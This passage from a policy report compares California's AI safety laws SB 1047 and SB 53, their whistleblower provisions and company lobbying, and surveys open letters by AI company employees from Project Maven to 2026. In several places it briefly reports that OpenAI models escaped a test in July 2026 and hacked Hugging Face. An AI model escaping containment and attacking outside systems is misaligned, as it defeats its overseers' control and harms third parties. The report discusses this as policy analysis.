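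SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The state can fine a large developer simply for not following its own published safety framework, whereas SB 1047's large penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policies. That partly meets Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. But the companies design the tests and write up the results, and after the September amendments no independent auditor has to check them.

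### Who can blow the whistle now?

The engineer in the earlier example discovers that her company has skipped a promised safety test. If the company is large enough, skipping the test now breaks the law, as it would have under SB 1047. SB 53's whistleblower section protects her only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If it doesn't, she can probably still rely on the Labor Code's general whistleblower section.

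She has less protection if she sees a danger that breaks no law. SB 1047 would have protected her whatever her job, but SB 53 protects only risk staff who have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities has no protection under the new law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualified.

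The law improved on SB 1047 for the people it covers. They can report to a federal authority or a manager, whereas SB 1047 explicitly banned retaliation only for reports to two state officials.

The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought these provisions unnecessary. They argued that existing law set a clear line by tying protection to illegal acts, while researchers could reasonably disagree about what counted as a danger. The governor's experts had considered that same link to illegality a gap in the law.

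### The companies and SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, which it said would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It argued that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not name OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI.

OpenAI had separately asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which did not name SB 53. The bill did part of what he asked by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules that were at least as strict.

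In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted the state to "expand safeguards".

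Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had decided the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The September 2025 amendments help explain why, because they limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that did actual harm. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. SB 1047 might have required a report, but only if the models involved had been large enough.

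New York has also enacted a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with California's.

Newsom has since revisited parts of the bill he vetoed. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development.

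## How does it compare with other letters by AI company employees?

In most of their letters, AI company staff have asked their own employers for something. The Call to Lead letter made its request to California's governor, which was unusual but had been done before.

| Letter | Addressed to | Demand | Signatories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's chief executive | Stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | Thousands of current staff | Google let the contract lapse |
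| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Resign and bring back Sam Altman | More than 700 current staff, out of about 770 | Altman returned within days |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | DeepMind's leaders | End military contracts | Nearly 200 current staff | Google later did more military work |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies | Adopt four principles on speaking out | 5 current and 8 former staff; 6 anonymous | California lawmakers took up part of it |
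| Call to Lead, September 2024 | Governor of California | Sign SB 1047 | At least 113 current and former staff; some anonymous | Veto |
| OpenAI restructuring, April 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Keep the nonprofit in control | More than 30 people, including nine former staff | The nonprofit kept formal control |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Nearly 900 staff; anonymity allowed | Both companies signed deals |
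| Google staff, April 2026 | Google's chief executive | Refuse classified military work | More than 600 current staff | Google signed the same day |
| Meta petition, May 2026 | Meta's leaders | Stop recording staff computer use to train AI | More than 1,600 current staff | Concessions, then a suspension after a data leak |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US government | Help build the means to slow AI development | More than 1,200 staff; about a quarter anonymous | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

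### The Right to Warn letter

Three months before the Call to Lead letter, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The four other current employees, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who signed as former employees, and Geoffrey Hinton, who endorsed the letter, all later signed the Call to Lead letter.

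The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could have shared it themselves, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Whistleblower law did not help much because it focused on illegal acts.

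They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested financial benefits from people who criticise it.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
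4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies, since few employers would agree in advance to let staff publish confidential material. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first. A company worried about leaks could therefore have reduced the risk by adopting the second principle and setting up such a channel.

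The letter did not mention SB 1047 or ask lawmakers for anything, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection soon used it to support the bill. The committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 18 June, opens with the letter's first three paragraphs and then presents the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know. The letter had asked only for voluntary promises, while the committee's staff used it to argue for a law. The analysis also misdates the letter to 2 June instead of 4 June and wrongly credits it only to OpenAI employees.

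The Right to Warn letter may also have influenced the bill's text. Later that summer, lawmakers closed the gap its signatories had complained about, but OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements had been in the news since May and could have prompted the same change.

Even the final bill would have met only some of the four demands, because it gave nobody a right to criticise a company in public or to publish confidential information. SB 53 later kept some of SB 1047's protections. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) praised the newer bill for letting employees report evidence of catastrophic risks to the authorities, although the signed law limits this to staff who work on those risks.

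### Earlier letters to employers

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Google's leaders resisted at first, and several employees resigned. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then chose not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

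The victory was smaller than it looked. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its public website.

The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 succeeded fastest. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all employees told the directors to reinstate him and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back in less than a week. Unlike the other letters to employers, this one defended a chief executive. Many signatories also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares.

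The Google DeepMind letter of May 2024 achieved much less. Nearly 200 employees asked their leaders to end contracts with military organisations, but Google kept its military business, and the same dispute recurred on a larger scale two years later.

### Restructuring, soldiers and keystrokes

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit parent should not give up control of the business. Later that month, former staff and outside experts made the same argument in an open letter to the two state attorneys general, who supervise charities (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and said it had talked to both attorneys general. It completed a revised restructuring in October. The letter may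 have helped, but the attorneys general were already examining the plan and Musk was already suing.

The next conflict was over military work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse as well. The signatories argued in their letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified signatures but let people hide their names.

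The Decoder counted about 225 signatures in the first days, and Nolan reported nearly 900 by 10 March. By then OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. At least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but employee pressure wasn't the only reason, since customers were also boycotting ChatGPT.

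More than 100 Google AI employees had separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. In March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the government for labelling it a "supply-chain risk". They said they were acting in a personal capacity.

On 27 April, Google staff tried again with a letter. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon. The letter kept gaining signatures, and a DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand. In May, DeepMind workers in Britain voted to unionise, partly to fight military uses of their work.

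The 2026 petition at Meta was about the employees' own working conditions. Meta had begun recording mouse movements, keystrokes and screen content to train AI models. The *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative* demanded an end to this and complained that staff who asked about privacy reviews had not been given any completed ones. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that employees put up flyers in at least five American offices on 12 May and that more than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June.

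Meta made small concessions in June, when it let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and ask for exemptions. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta suspended the programme later that month because sensitive data had been left exposed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) mentions both the protests and the leak in its account of the suspension. The petition probably won the June concessions, but the leak seems to have contributed more to the suspension.

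### A petition the companies liked

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, is the most useful contrast with the Call to Lead letter. Both asked a government to act on the risks of powerful AI, and Jan Leike and Chris Olah signed both. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

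The request was also much less specific. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They named no bill and did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the statement understated the danger.

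*Pacing the Frontier* had about ten times as many signatories as the Call to Lead letter. One likely reason is that its wording asked for less, which can attract more people. Other likely reasons are that the companies had grown, senior executives had signed, and an OpenAI model had just hacked another company.

Even with that support, most employees did not sign. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 per cent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI operations. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. If people want anonymity even when their bosses agree with them, the anonymous signatories of the Call to Lead letter may not all have withheld their names out of fear of their employers.

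### What set the Call to Lead letter apart

AI insiders had appealed to governments before this letter. Saunders and Kokotajlo had written to Newsom about the same bill in August. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had asked governments to impose a pause on training the most powerful models if the companies would not agree to one. A few DeepMind researchers signed it, but it was not an employees' letter and did not back a bill.

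Employees had also contradicted their employers before, as in the Project Maven letter. The "Call to Lead" letter was new because a large group that included current staff asked a government to enact a particular bill while their own companies were fighting it. None of the earlier letters in the table did this, though the press could have missed a smaller petition.

The signatories tied themselves to the details of a specific bill, including SB 1047's computing threshold and its effect on open models, so people who shared their fears could still refuse to sign because they disliked the bill. But supporting a bill also meant that the governor had to give a clear answer by a fixed date, whereas a company can respond to a request for a better "culture" with a friendly statement.

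The letter was also awkward for the companies in a way that *Pacing the Frontier* was not. OpenAI had told lawmakers that the bill would harm innovation, but 15 of its employees publicly asked the governor to sign it. Those who signed by name took a larger risk than people who signed a statement their chief executive supported.

### When have such letters worked?

The November 2023 letter worked because the threat to quit was credible. Nearly everyone had signed, another employer had offered to hire them, and OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. The Project Maven signatories had less leverage, since Google could replace a few people who resigned but did not want to lose many more. Google could also give up one contract without changing its main business.

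By 2026 that power had shrunk. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google could say it was only doing the same. The government had also punished Anthropic for refusing, which made it riskier for Google to agree with its staff.

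A threat to quit would have done little for the Call to Lead signatories, because Newsom did not employ them and resignations at OpenAI would have hurt a company that opposed the bill. They could offer the governor only their credibility and their knowledge of the industry. They might have pressed their employers to stop opposing the bill, but the 15 signatories at OpenAI were too few to have much leverage.

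The 2025 letter on OpenAI's restructuring is a closer comparison because it also went to state officials. Those officials already had legal power over the nonprofit, and OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could go ahead. The signatories were asking them to use that power against one company. SB 1047, by contrast, would have created new duties for a whole industry, and prominent members of Newsom's own party were urging him not to sign it.

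Ten letters that differ in almost every respect are too few to establish a rule. Their success also depends on when one judges it. The Project Maven letter was a clear success in 2018, but a much more doubtful one after Google dropped its pledge.

The list leaves out private pressure. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case using internal Slack messages, and there are probably others that no reporter has found. If private pressure often works, public letters may mostly come from employees who failed to persuade their bosses, and judging by the letters alone would make staff seem less influential than they are.

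Fear can also stop people from writing letters. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported their warning of a "chilling" effect. OpenAI had endorsed the petition that 394 of its employees signed that summer, so the dismissals don't show that signing a petition is dangerous. But employees who are unsure what their company will tolerate may be less willing to sign a letter it opposes.
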